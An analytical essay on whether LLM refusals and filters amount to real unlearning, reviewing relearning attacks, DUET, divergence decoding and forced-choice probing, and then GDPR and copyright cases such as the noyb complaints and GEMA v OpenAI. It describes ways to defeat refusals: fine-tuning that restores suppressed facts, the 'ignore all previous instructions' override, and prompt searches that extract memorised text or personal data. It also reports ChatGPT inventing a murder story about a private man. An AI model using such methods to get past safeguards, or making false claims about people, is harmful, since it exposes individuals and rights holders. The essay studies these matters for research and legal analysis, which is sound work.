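Training on one part of the forget set and testing on the rest is more informative, because the training data then doesn't contain the answers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 3B after five widely used methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, had made the model forget a set of facts. Fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of those facts brought back a substantial part of the others. Presumably the facts were still in the model, and fine-tuning removed a tendency not to answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even data containing none of the target material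 can have this effect, whereas ideally it would not restore anything in a retrained model.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the weakness to the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most. Existing methods mainly alter these dominant directions, which further training easily restores. A method that targets the minor directions resisted such retraining better in tests on hazardous knowledge. The size of this advantage depends on the attacker's effort, which researchers usually keep small. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, allows the attacker 50 documents and five passes, and claims only to rank methods under those limits.

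None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), including its own, withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. Applying the unlearning update again restored some of the effect, and the paper suggests that companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights could do this after each customer's training. This might help against customers who recover books by fine-tuning on another author's novels, but it does nothing once the weights are public.

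### Training a prompt's refusals into the weights

*DUET* starts from in-context unlearning and tries to make it permanent. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives an instruction to respond as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. A second copy, the student, receives the same questions without the instruction and learns to imitate the teacher. Training minimises

Σ ℓ(g_θ(x), g_ref(x₀ + x)),

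where x is the question, x₀ is the instruction, g_θ and g_ref are the scores that student and teacher give to a possible next token, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The sum runs over the teacher's highest-scoring tokens. For Harry Potter, 100 questions about the books and 100 about other things were enough. Before training, names from the books were among the likeliest first words of a reply. Afterwards, words such as "None" and "Unfortunately" had replaced them.

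The student keeps refusing when a user tells it to ignore all previous instructions, whereas the prompted teacher largely stops forgetting once the unlearning instruction is removed. The student's result is limited evidence of robustness, because its prompt contains no unlearning instruction to ignore. A harder test would be to supply the first few words of the answer, since the training mainly changes how a reply begins.

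DUET also uses the wrong training target for removal. The student is trained to imitate a model that still has the books memorised but outputs refusals when asked about them, so even a perfect student would reproduce suppression. This is still useful to someone who plans to publish the weights, because the refusals come with the downloaded model.

### Imitating the retrained model instead

Divergence decoding aims at the retrained reference. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, train two small models, p on data that includes the material to be forgotten and q on data that doesn't. The difference between them estimates how the missing data would have changed the large model P. For each possible next token, the system computes

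new score = score_P + α · (score_q − score_p),

where α sets the strength of the correction. If p finds an author's real birthplace much more probable than q does, its score falls. Tokens that p and q find equally probable keep their scores.

Running three models at once takes extra computation, so Merchant and Levy also used distillation, training the large model to reproduce the corrected probabilities by itself. They tested both the three-model version and the distilled one on Llama-3.1-8B with 20 forgotten TOFU authors. In the table, higher forgetting scores mean the model reveals less, and higher privacy scores mean it is harder to tell that the authors were in the training data.

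| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence decoding, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Distilled version | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Divergence decoding came very close to the retrained model, and the distilled version was nearly as close. When Merchant and Levy sampled many replies to each question, the distilled model leaked no more than the retrained one. This is much better evidence of forgetting than a refusal rate.

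However, the match depends on choosing α well. The privacy score was 0.95 at α = 1.5, but only 0.53 at α = 1 and 0.73 at α = 2. Merchant and Levy could tell which setting was best because they had the retrained model to compare with. A company without one would have to guess, or set α using smaller models.

When the method runs with three models, it is suppression by design, since the large model's weights don't change. The distilled version more plausibly removes content than DUET does, because it copies an estimate of the retrained model. Merchant and Levy add that distillation would alter layers throughout the network, most strongly in the middle, where earlier research suggests that models often store facts. But they measured this before changing any weights, so it shows which layers training would change, not what content would remain. The distilled model would also have to withstand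 quantisation and relearning, which undid the unlearning in earlier methods.

The method works less well on memorised passages, and it did worse than simpler approaches at stopping models from reciting news articles. Merchant and Levy found that tiny models which only count three-word sequences could prevent much of this recitation with almost no compute.

### Taking away the option to refuse

A refusal hides what a model knows, so some researchers test models without giving them a chance to refuse. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, using four-option questions about photographs of fictitious people. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's choice instead of waiting for a reply. A model that knows nothing should be right about 25% of the time.

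Qwen3-VL-8B refused all 120 questions when a prompt told it to answer only "I don't know". When it had to choose an answer under the same prompt, it was right 43.3% of the time, which is direct evidence that a model can refuse every question and still know some of the answers. Without the prompt, it was right 64.2% of the time. The instruction lowered the forced-choice score by 21 points without changing any weights, so a lower score doesn't prove that knowledge is gone.

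Chen and colleagues' own method combines training that makes the right answer less probable with training that teaches refusals by imitating a prompted copy of the model, much as DUET does. Together they lowered forced-choice accuracy to 15.8%. Although this is below the 25% expected by chance, the model does not seem to have merely learned to avoid the right answer, which would let an attacker find it by looking for the least likely option. The right answer was not concentrated in last place, and accuracy was 27.7% when the researchers rotated the options through all four positions.

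The paper describes the two kinds of training as separate channels, one for knowledge and one for behaviour, but its results don't support such a clean division. The training worked only when both kinds were combined. Forced-choice accuracy was 58.3% without the refusal training, barely below the original, and 50.0% without the training against the right answer. The 50.0% is also the closest result to a forced-choice test of DUET's approach, and it is no better than the 43.3% achieved with the prompt alone.

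Even the combined method left some knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter model, which still chose correctly on 40.0% of reworded questions with altered photographs, down from 60.8%, although it was free to refuse. Rewording alone had recovered almost nothing, so the forgetting was probably tied in part to the original photographs. The method worked much better on a smaller Qwen model, which chose correctly 7.5% of the time.

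### Starting without the data

Retraining on filtered data provides a baseline for all these methods, because the resulting model was never trained on the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured how much adversarial fine-tuning models needed to match an unfiltered model's knowledge of the target subject. A model that had unlearned the subject with RMU needed at most 50 steps, or 13 million tokens about the subject, while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens. RMU had evidently left in place most of what the model needed to regain that knowledge.

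The size of this advantage depends on the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), restoring a subject in models with 1.8 billion parameters took 13 times as many tokens after removing individual tokens from the training data as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after removing whole documents. The gap widened with model size. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

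Resistance to relearning is not quite the same as removal, though. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with gradient ascent during the original training, which more than doubled resistance compared with filtering alone. It is harder to teach the subject to such a model than to one that never encountered it. Like a refusal, this resistance can go beyond what the reference would show.

These experiments concern whole subjects, such as hazardous biology, where an attacker may have good training material and want the model to acquire a skill. An attacker who wants a memorised novel gains nothing by training the model on it, because she would need a copy to do so. For publishers, rounding the weights and training on other books are more relevant threats, because either can bring text back without anyone supplying it.

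## Whether refusal satisfies a right to erasure of personal data

A private person may have a right to more than a chatbot's refusal to repeat information about her. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data. One of six grounds must apply, for example that the person has withdrawn consent or that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and the organisation's other legal duties.

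On the wording of the GDPR alone, a provider that blocks a statement but leaves the weights unchanged seems to have restricted the data, not erased it. The GDPR uses a separate word, restriction, for keeping data but limiting its use, and one of its examples is making the data unavailable to users. An instruction never to discuss someone does almost the same thing. People can ask for restriction under Article 18, but mostly as a temporary measure or because they prefer it to erasure. A provider can still argue that a reliable refusal is enough, because the GDPR doesn't define erasure. It refers to "erasure or destruction", which suggests that an organisation can erase data without destroying it, and in 2018 the Austrian data protection authority accepted anonymisation as a form of erasure. Treating a refusal as restriction assumes that the weights contain personal data, and European regulators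 have disagreed about that.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data, which is the position most favourable to providers. The discussion paper comes from a German regional authority, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. It gives the example of the name Mia Müller, which a typical model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training gives the model numbers that describe how such fragments tend to follow one another. According to the paper, neither the fragments nor the numbers point to a particular woman, whereas an IP address or a vehicle identification number can lead to a particular person, and the EU's highest court has treated both as personal data. If the model holds no personal data, Article 17 can't apply to it, though the article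 can still apply to users' prompts and the chatbot's replies.

This argument would also imply that a typed document contains no personal data, because its individual letters don't point to anyone. But a document can identify someone through the arrangement of its letters. The Hamburg authority rejects a comparison with encryption because no key can restore a model's whole training set. But Article 17 concerns one person's data, and a model that has lost most of its training set can still reproduce a single record exactly.

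The paper's other argument is stronger. Under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The paper describes extraction attacks as expensive work for experts, and suggests that bypassing a provider's safeguards may break German criminal law. It argues that the $200 or so spent on one attack covers the queries but not the labour, or the comparison of the results with nine terabytes of text. That is a fair point about researchers, who need to prove where a phone number came from, but a stalker can ring the number without proving its source. And someone who downloads an open model and runs it without a system prompt hasn't bypassed a provider's safeguards.

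Other regulators already held a different view. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, noted in October 2024 that numbers that encode data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identification, so in its view, whether a model's contents are personal data depends on how likely people are to use an identifying prompt in a given application.

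The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, settled on something similar in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the training data:

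- the probability that someone extracts her data directly from the model;
- the probability that someone obtains it through queries, intentionally or not.

Both take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the provider or anyone else, including people who were never meant to have access. Cost, time and available technology all matter. An authority may therefore expect less testing of a model that only a few employees can use than of a public one.

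National authorities must take "utmost account" of this opinion, whereas the Hamburg paper was meant to stimulate debate. Under the EDPB's test, a system prompt is relevant only to the second probability, that of obtaining personal data through queries. The EDPB says that measures applied to outputs may not reduce direct extraction. It also lists techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data among the extra steps that can help a company justify using a model, but it doesn't say that suppressing data counts as erasing it.

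The definition of personal data may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can. This would hardly help a company that holds the model's weights, because it has better means of extracting the data than anyone else, but it might help a firm that only rents access to the model. The EDPB opposed the change in February 2026.

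Another clause in the same proposal bears more directly on the dispute over unlearning. It covers sensitive data, such as health records, that has unintentionally ended up in a model. The company would have to remove this data or, if removal took disproportionate effort, effectively stop it from appearing in outputs. This would write a preference for removal over suppression into law, at least for sensitive data. EU governments were still discussing the GDPR and AI in September 2026, when noyb's *AI* criticised a leaked proposal from Ireland, which held the Council presidency, for putting AI companies' profits before fundamental rights. The definition had not changed by then.

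### When a filter may replace retraining

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, adopts the EDPB's test and adds that large language models trained on public sources generally do contain personal data. The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy because retraining erases data "at the heart of the model". A provider can handle requests in batches, but the GDPR gives it one month to respond, and two more for complex cases, so it may need a filter until the next model is ready.

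If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters in response to an erasure request, as long as the provider demonstrates that they are effective and robust, meaning that "they cannot be circumvented". No guardrail in the extraction experiments would meet that requirement if it were read literally. The CNIL may mean only that people can't get round the filter by means they are reasonably likely to use, which is the standard in its companion guidance. Even then, an instruction that a few added tokens can defeat is unlikely to qualify unless the provider shows that its users could not realistically find such tokens.

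Whether retraining is proportionate depends on the sensitivity of the data and the cost to the company. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a provider to erase his data from a large language model trained on public sources. The provider may in principle refuse, because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model built for insurers reveals how much a customer received for a claim. This provider must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, a provider may have to grant requests that it can now refuse.

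The CNIL's companion guidance, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), is more favourable to guardrails. Even if a model contains personal data, the use of a system built around it may fall outside the GDPR when the probability of extraction through that system is insignificant. None of the other regulators comes as close to saying that only behaviour matters. To qualify, the provider must prevent even malicious users from reaching the model itself and must always test the system with attacks. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

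These texts have changed as the law has developed. The CNIL published an earlier version of its guidance on rights, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), five months before the EDPB's opinion. It announced its advice on robust filters in July 2025, and the current versions of both texts are dated 5 January 2026.

### California's definition

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main consumer privacy law so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". This is nearly the opposite of Hamburg's position on model weights, and the law does not specify how much effort it can take to produce the output.

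The right to delete is narrower than this definition suggests. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so text scraped from other people's websites may fall outside it. The law also excludes much publicly available information. Where the right does apply, state regulations let a business comply by permanently erasing the information, de-identifying it or combining it into aggregate figures, but they don't mention blocking it. Because the statute refers to AI systems and not to models, its wording still leaves a provider room to argue that a chatbot with a good enough filter is no longer "capable of outputting" the information.

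### One request under each position

Suppose a chatbot tells anyone who asks that Eva, who has never been in public life, went bankrupt in 2009. This is true, and the model learned it from a web page. Eva has a valid ground for erasure under the GDPR. The provider adds an instruction not to discuss her finances and tells her the matter is closed.

| Position | Does her right reach the weights? | Is the instruction enough? |
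|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | No | Yes, if the chatbot really stops making the statement |
| EDPB | Yes, unless the chance of obtaining the fact is insignificant | The opinion doesn't settle this, but an instruction doesn't prevent direct extraction |
| CNIL | Yes, on the same test | Only if retraining is disproportionate and the provider shows that the block is robust |
| California | Only if the deletion right covers the information | Perhaps irrelevant, since bankruptcies are usually public records |

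A weak instruction isn't enough even under the Hamburg position, because if someone asks a slightly different question and the chatbot mentions the bankruptcy, the provider has again processed Eva's data in an output. Under the CNIL's approach, a provider that also sells access to the model has to give its customers the means to apply the block, because an instruction in the provider's chat app won't protect Eva in those customers' apps.

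The EDPB's position matters most if the provider trained on the page unlawfully. Eva's complaint then covers the use of her data as well as its disclosure, and an authority can order the provider to erase part of the dataset or, if necessary, the whole model. However, if the provider makes the model truly anonymous after unlawful training, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. Eva could still complain about the training, but the provider could keep using whatever the model had learned from it.

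### The complaints against OpenAI

The privacy organisation noyb has brought two cases that test these positions. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong, and noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI had told him that it couldn't stop ChatGPT from generating the false date. According to noyb, the company said it could block prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

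In the second, more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received 21 years in prison. The story was false, but his home town and the number of his sons were right. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, under which a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. It asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, and to restrict the processing of Holmen's data in the meantime.

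Retraining would be an odd remedy here, because there was presumably no report of these murders to remove from the training data. A model that had never seen Holmen's name might invent something just as bad. Suppression fits this complaint better than removal, and the fine-tuning that noyb requests would probably work by suppression anyway, as such methods usually do.

ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system, as Dawn (2025) reported. It isn't clear what it means for an invented story to be in the system. The saved conversation still exists, and a model might produce the story again without web search, but the model need not contain a stored record of it. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, raises the prior question of whether a hallucination is personal data at all, and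 says the answer depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A prison sentence attached to a real name and town surely appears factual. The EDPB's opinion also suggests that such a story is personal data, since it includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically.

Neither complaint has produced a ruling. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried conciliation and then decided that it wasn't solely responsible for the case, and a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission took it up in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the case as pending in October 2026. The Irish authority had also become the lead authority for Holmen's complaint by June 2025, according to noyb, which still listed that complaint as pending around November 2026.

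The Irish authority has dealt with at least one other complaint against OpenAI. The decision (Data Protection Commission, 2026) concerns someone who asked in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model. That was a request for access, so the decision leaves the question about erasure open.

### What Google Spain decided about suppression

European law has accepted suppression as a remedy before. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González objected that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The EU's highest court held that a search engine may have to remove links to such pages from the results for a person's name, even if their publication was lawful. The pages stay online, and people can still find them with other search terms.

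Eva's request looks very similar, since she also wants to stop strangers from learning about an old debt by typing in her name. If the analogy holds, the provider would only have to block the bankruptcy in answers to questions that name her, and the block might not have to be perfect. In a later case about Google, in 2019, the court required measures that prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through a name search or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them. A decent guardrail could meet that standard much more easily than it could meet the CNIL's.

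But the court left the newspaper's page alone partly because the newspaper had its own right to publish it. A model provider can't point to a separate publisher in the same way, since it holds the weights and its own product generates the statement. Its reason for keeping the data is mostly that removal is expensive, which may be a good reason but is different from a right to publish.

Delisting is also technically much easier. A search engine can match a web address exactly and drop it from a list. A chatbot has no address for Eva's bankruptcy, and can express it in countless ways or hint at it in an answer about something else. And when a search result is false, there is usually a page behind it that someone can correct. Holmen had no such page to complain about. (His complaint does cite *Google Spain*, but only to argue about which authority should handle the case.)

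### What an optimised prompt could prove

The search that recovered a famous quotation from Llama-2 would be less useful to Eva than to a publisher. The search needs a target text, so anyone who used it to look for Eva's bankruptcy would already have to know about it. Success could suggest that the model holds the fact, but it wouldn't show that a stranger could discover it, which is what the EDPB and the CNIL ask about. Prompts that break refusals in general, without containing the answer, would be much better evidence under their test.

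Private facts are also very short. There are about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so specifying one takes

log₂ 36,500 ≈ 15.2 bits,

and a single Llama-2 token can carry about 15. Two optimised tokens therefore have ample room for any date. A search might make the model give a false date of birth for Schrems as readily as the true one, and a high compression ratio would prove nothing. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, which fits into three tokens. An investigator would have to run the same search for many wrong dates or numbers and check whether the right one needed a noticeably shorter prompt.

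A simpler test would be to ask the ordinary question a few hundred times. If a tenth of the replies gave the right date, the model would almost certainly have learned something about it, and anyone could repeat the test. The EDPB's opinion expressly covers such probabilistic extraction.

The Hamburg authority would probably dismiss an optimised prompt as the product of disproportionate effort. That position is easier to defend for a closed chatbot than for a small open model, where anyone with a suitable graphics card can search for such a prompt. In California, one working prompt might be enough to show that a system is "capable of outputting" the information, but a court would need some way to exclude information that came from the prompt.

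A failed search for a prompt that gets around the instruction wouldn't clear the provider. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to that kind of attack. It also puts the burden on the provider, which may breach its duty of accountability if it can't document that its measures work. Eva wouldn't have to find such a prompt, but in practice she may still have to do some of the searching, because the CNIL lets developers ask people for the prompts that reveal their data.

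### Keeping a list of people to forget

To block statements about Eva, the provider has to keep enough information to recognise her. This is probably lawful, because the GDPR lets organisations retain data they need to meet a legal duty, and California's law expressly allows a confidential record of deletion requests. But a name alone is often not enough to identify someone. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. To block statements about this Eva and not others with her name, a provider would also need her town, age or employer.

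Storing a scrambled version of each name gives little protection, because anyone who obtains the list can scramble the names in a telephone directory and look for matches. Unusual refusals can also reveal who is on the list, and the CNIL wants providers to measure how much a blacklist increases this risk.

Its preferred solution is a general rule that detects personal data in outputs and replaces it with pseudonyms, whoever the person is. The rule needs no list, and it protects people who have never made a request. It suits a model that helps insurers, which has no reason to name anyone. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which would have to distinguish public figures from private people because users expect it to answer questions about politicians and actors. A model could get this wrong in a case like Holmen's. ChatGPT introduced him as a man who had "gained attention due to a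 tragic event", so a model applying the rule might have treated him as a public figure because of a story it had invented.

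## Whether refusal answers a copyright claim over memorised text

Eva wanted a fact about her kept quiet. A songwriter wants people to hear her words, but she has the right to decide who copies them. A chatbot company can infringe that right in two ways after it has trained a model. The chatbot may recite her lyrics to a user, and the model may itself contain a copy of them. An instruction to refuse can prevent only the recitation. (The company also copied the lyrics when it assembled its training data, but nothing it does to the finished model can undo that.)

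A company that loses in court can obey an order to stop its model reciting a song by adding a good enough guardrail. If the order is against keeping a copy in the weights, the company may have to retrain or withdraw the model, and US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending, according to Lemley and Cooper, but until November 2025 courts and litigants paid little attention to the legal status of the model itself.

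### Whether memorised text counts as a copy

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. A DVD is a copy of a film, although nobody can see the film by looking at the disc. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) accept that much of what a model learns is general and not a copy of anything, but argue that a model which has memorised a text is a copy of that text in the legal sense. They describe recitation as "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause". On this view, instructing a model to refuse can prevent recitation but does not remove the copy.

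OpenAI argued in a German case about song lyrics that a model's parameters reflect relationships between words across the whole training set, and that probabilities for particular words arise only when the model processes a user's message. In its view, "memorisation" is just a name for a model's ability to generate training text in response to certain inputs.

OpenAI is right that the weights don't contain a lyric as a string of letters. But if two models receive the same question and only one can answer with the lyric, the difference must lie in their weights. GEMA, the music-rights society that brought the case, argued that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function that always gives the same probabilities for the same input. OpenAI replied that it keeps adjusting the parameters after the initial training, but this doesn't affect whether a particular version holds the lyric.

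Another common argument against a stored copy is that the model's weights are too small to contain one. In a London case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, an expert compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with weights of 3.44 gigabytes, some 64,000 times smaller. At that size the model can't store all its training images, but it could still store some of them. There is room in 3.44 gigabytes for thousands of ordinary photographs, and for many more song lyrics, which take up only a few kilobytes each.

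Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will compromise and find a copy in the model only if extracting the work is straightforward. They think this is the likeliest result under current law, but an unsatisfying one as policy. (Cooper also co-wrote *The Files are in the Computer*. Lemley has represented Anthropic and Meta in copyright cases, though by July 2026 he had no clients in this area.)

Under their test, a refusal could affect even the claim about the weights, because it makes extraction harder. Much would depend on whether a court tested the chatbot with its instructions or the model alone. If it tested the chatbot, the same file of weights could be a copy when one firm runs it but not when another firm adds a sentence to the prompt, which seems an odd way to decide what a file contains. For an open model, a court could hardly give the company credit for an instruction that anyone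 who downloads the weights can leave out. Even a closed model with good safeguards would be a hard case, because a judge could reasonably call extraction either difficult or straightforward when it takes hundreds of automated attempts, as it did for Ahmed and colleagues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

The German case is the clearest ruling so far that a model can contain an infringing copy. GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to LG München I's November 2025 judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, GEMA's lawyers got their evidence by asking ChatGPT for the words of each song, then for the chorus and the first and second verses. ChatGPT produced the lyrics with some changes. It hadn't looked them up online, and nobody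 disputed that they were in the training data.

The Munich court found infringements in both the models and their outputs, and made a separate order for each. One forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models, as it had in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The other forbids it to reproduce them or make them publicly available in the chatbot's outputs. Each breach can cost up to €250,000.

The court decided whether the models had memorised the lyrics by comparing the originals with the replies to simple prompts. It held that a memorised text is a reproduction because the model holds it in physical form and people can perceive it indirectly, with technical help. GEMA didn't have to point to a separate record of each song, because a work broken up into parameters is still physically fixed. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court compared the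 model to MP3 files, which also store a song in a form that nobody can hear without decoding software. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers the copies a company makes when it prepares a dataset, but not those it makes by training the model.

If ChatGPT had always refused to give these lyrics, OpenAI would not have infringed copyright through the chatbot's replies. GEMA would also have had no reproduced lyrics to prove that the models held a copy. Schwarzschild and colleagues worry about this illusion of compliance, which could have decided the case here.

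If GEMA had proved the memorisation in some other way, however, a refusal probably wouldn't have defeated the claim about the model. OpenAI could have argued that nobody can perceive a lyric that the chatbot never gives. *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*, by the German law firm HÄRTING, might have supported that argument, because it reads the judgment as treating whether the output is reproducible in practice as decisive, not how the model stores it. But a DVD is still a copy when it is locked in a cupboard, and OpenAI could delete the instruction to refuse at any time and make the lyrics available again.

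A refusal that OpenAI added only after GEMA complained would have helped even less. German courts usually presume that an infringer may infringe again until it signs an undertaking to stop, with a penalty for breach. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from the German chatbot in April 2025, but the order still covers that model.

OpenAI also told the court that "unlearning" a particular text is impossible given the current state of research. That may be fair, but it would make it awkward for the company to present an instruction to refuse as unlearning. GEMA answered that OpenAI could train a new model on data with the duplicates properly removed, or pay for licences. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court found OpenAI negligent and refused it a six-month grace period.

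The ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists *GEMA v. OpenAI* as pending at the higher regional court in Munich. The right GEMA relied on comes from EU law, so the EU's highest court could eventually settle the matter for every member state.

### What the EU's highest court may leave open

That court already has a case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, but may not use it to decide whether a model can be a copy. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them. The court's Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller. In their May 2026 *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues urged the judges to be cautious.

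On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general, advised the court to decline to answer the questions about training (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The judges need not follow his advice. He found nothing to suggest that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The case also rests on a special right of press publishers over online uses of their work, and he doesn't regard training as an online use. He still discusses training and the trained model, but warns that some of these views are provisional.

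The Advocate General wants the Court of Justice of the European Union to focus on retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches articles from the web while it prepares an answer. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his conclusion that retrieving and reusing press articles in this way may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances.

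An instruction not to reproduce articles is much better suited to this complaint than to GEMA's, because the text comes from a website and the weights may contain nothing that needs removing. Even a perfect refusal might still not fully answer the complaint. Szpunar considers that the system may make technical copies while it retrieves an article, and that some of these may matter legally whatever the chatbot then tells the user.

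If the judges follow his advice, the Munich appeal court will have no binding guidance on memorised lyrics. It could then decide the point itself or send its own question to the EU's court.

### Getty and the downloaded weights

The London case ended a week before the Munich one and is often cited as the opposite result. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the pictures users received. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explains in the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) that Stability had blocked the prompts Getty said had produced infringing images, which substantially gave Getty what it wanted from that claim.

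Blocking a list of known prompts is a weak form of suppression, because a user may get the same picture with different words. A perfectly reliable refusal would have given Getty more protection than the block it accepted. Getty gave up the claim, so the judge never had to decide whether the block was sufficient.

Getty had also dropped its claim about training, because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright argument was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by letting people in the country download the weights. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to train the model. It didn't contend that the weights contained the photographs.

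The judge accepted that a file of weights can be an infringing copy, even though it isn't a physical object. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that these weights never had. She relied on an earlier case about PlayStation games, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copy.

The two courts had very different evidence. GEMA showed ChatGPT reciting the songs. In London, the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's. The judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, which favours AI companies, but a claimant who could prove memorisation could still argue that the weights contain a copy.

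If that argument succeeded, English law might distinguish sharply between removal and suppression. Under the memory chip reasoning, a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the work, so removing the photograph from the weights would end the infringement from then on, while refusing to reproduce it would not.

Perfect refusals would have made no difference to the copyright claim Getty lost. The judge held that using a service on foreign servers doesn't import the model into the UK, so the claim covered only downloaded weights, and guardrails give no protection once people have the weights.

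The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that the appeal had a real prospect of success and raised a new and important point of law. Another entry in Hogan Lovells' tracker, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, lists the appeal as pending.

### Fair use in the United States

No US court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of what it has memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper. Some early claimants argued that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on their work, but courts generally rejected this. The leading cases are about the copies companies make for training, and they depend on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying after a court weighs factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

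In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found the training fair even though he assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books and retained compressed copies of them. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and the authors didn't claim that its chatbot, Claude, had ever given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if it had. He didn't need to determine how much text an attacker could extract, since he had already assumed that the models could recite the books.

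In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's service as if its filters never let memorised text through, so a perfectly reliable refusal would have changed nothing. The case is good evidence that suppression can help a defendant. But the filters couldn't help Anthropic with the millions of pirated books it had downloaded and kept. Alsup did not excuse those copies, and the company later settled the claim for $1.5 billion.

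The amount of extractable text mattered more in *Kadrey v Meta*. Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests in which Meta's Llama models gave no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to bring out training text, and he considered this too little to matter. Meta had also trained the models to avoid reciting their training data, so the figure reflects suppression as well as how much the models had memorised. The plaintiffs' books may also have been ones that Llama had not memorised well. The first Harry Potter book, which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues later recovered almost in full from a Llama model, was not part of the case.

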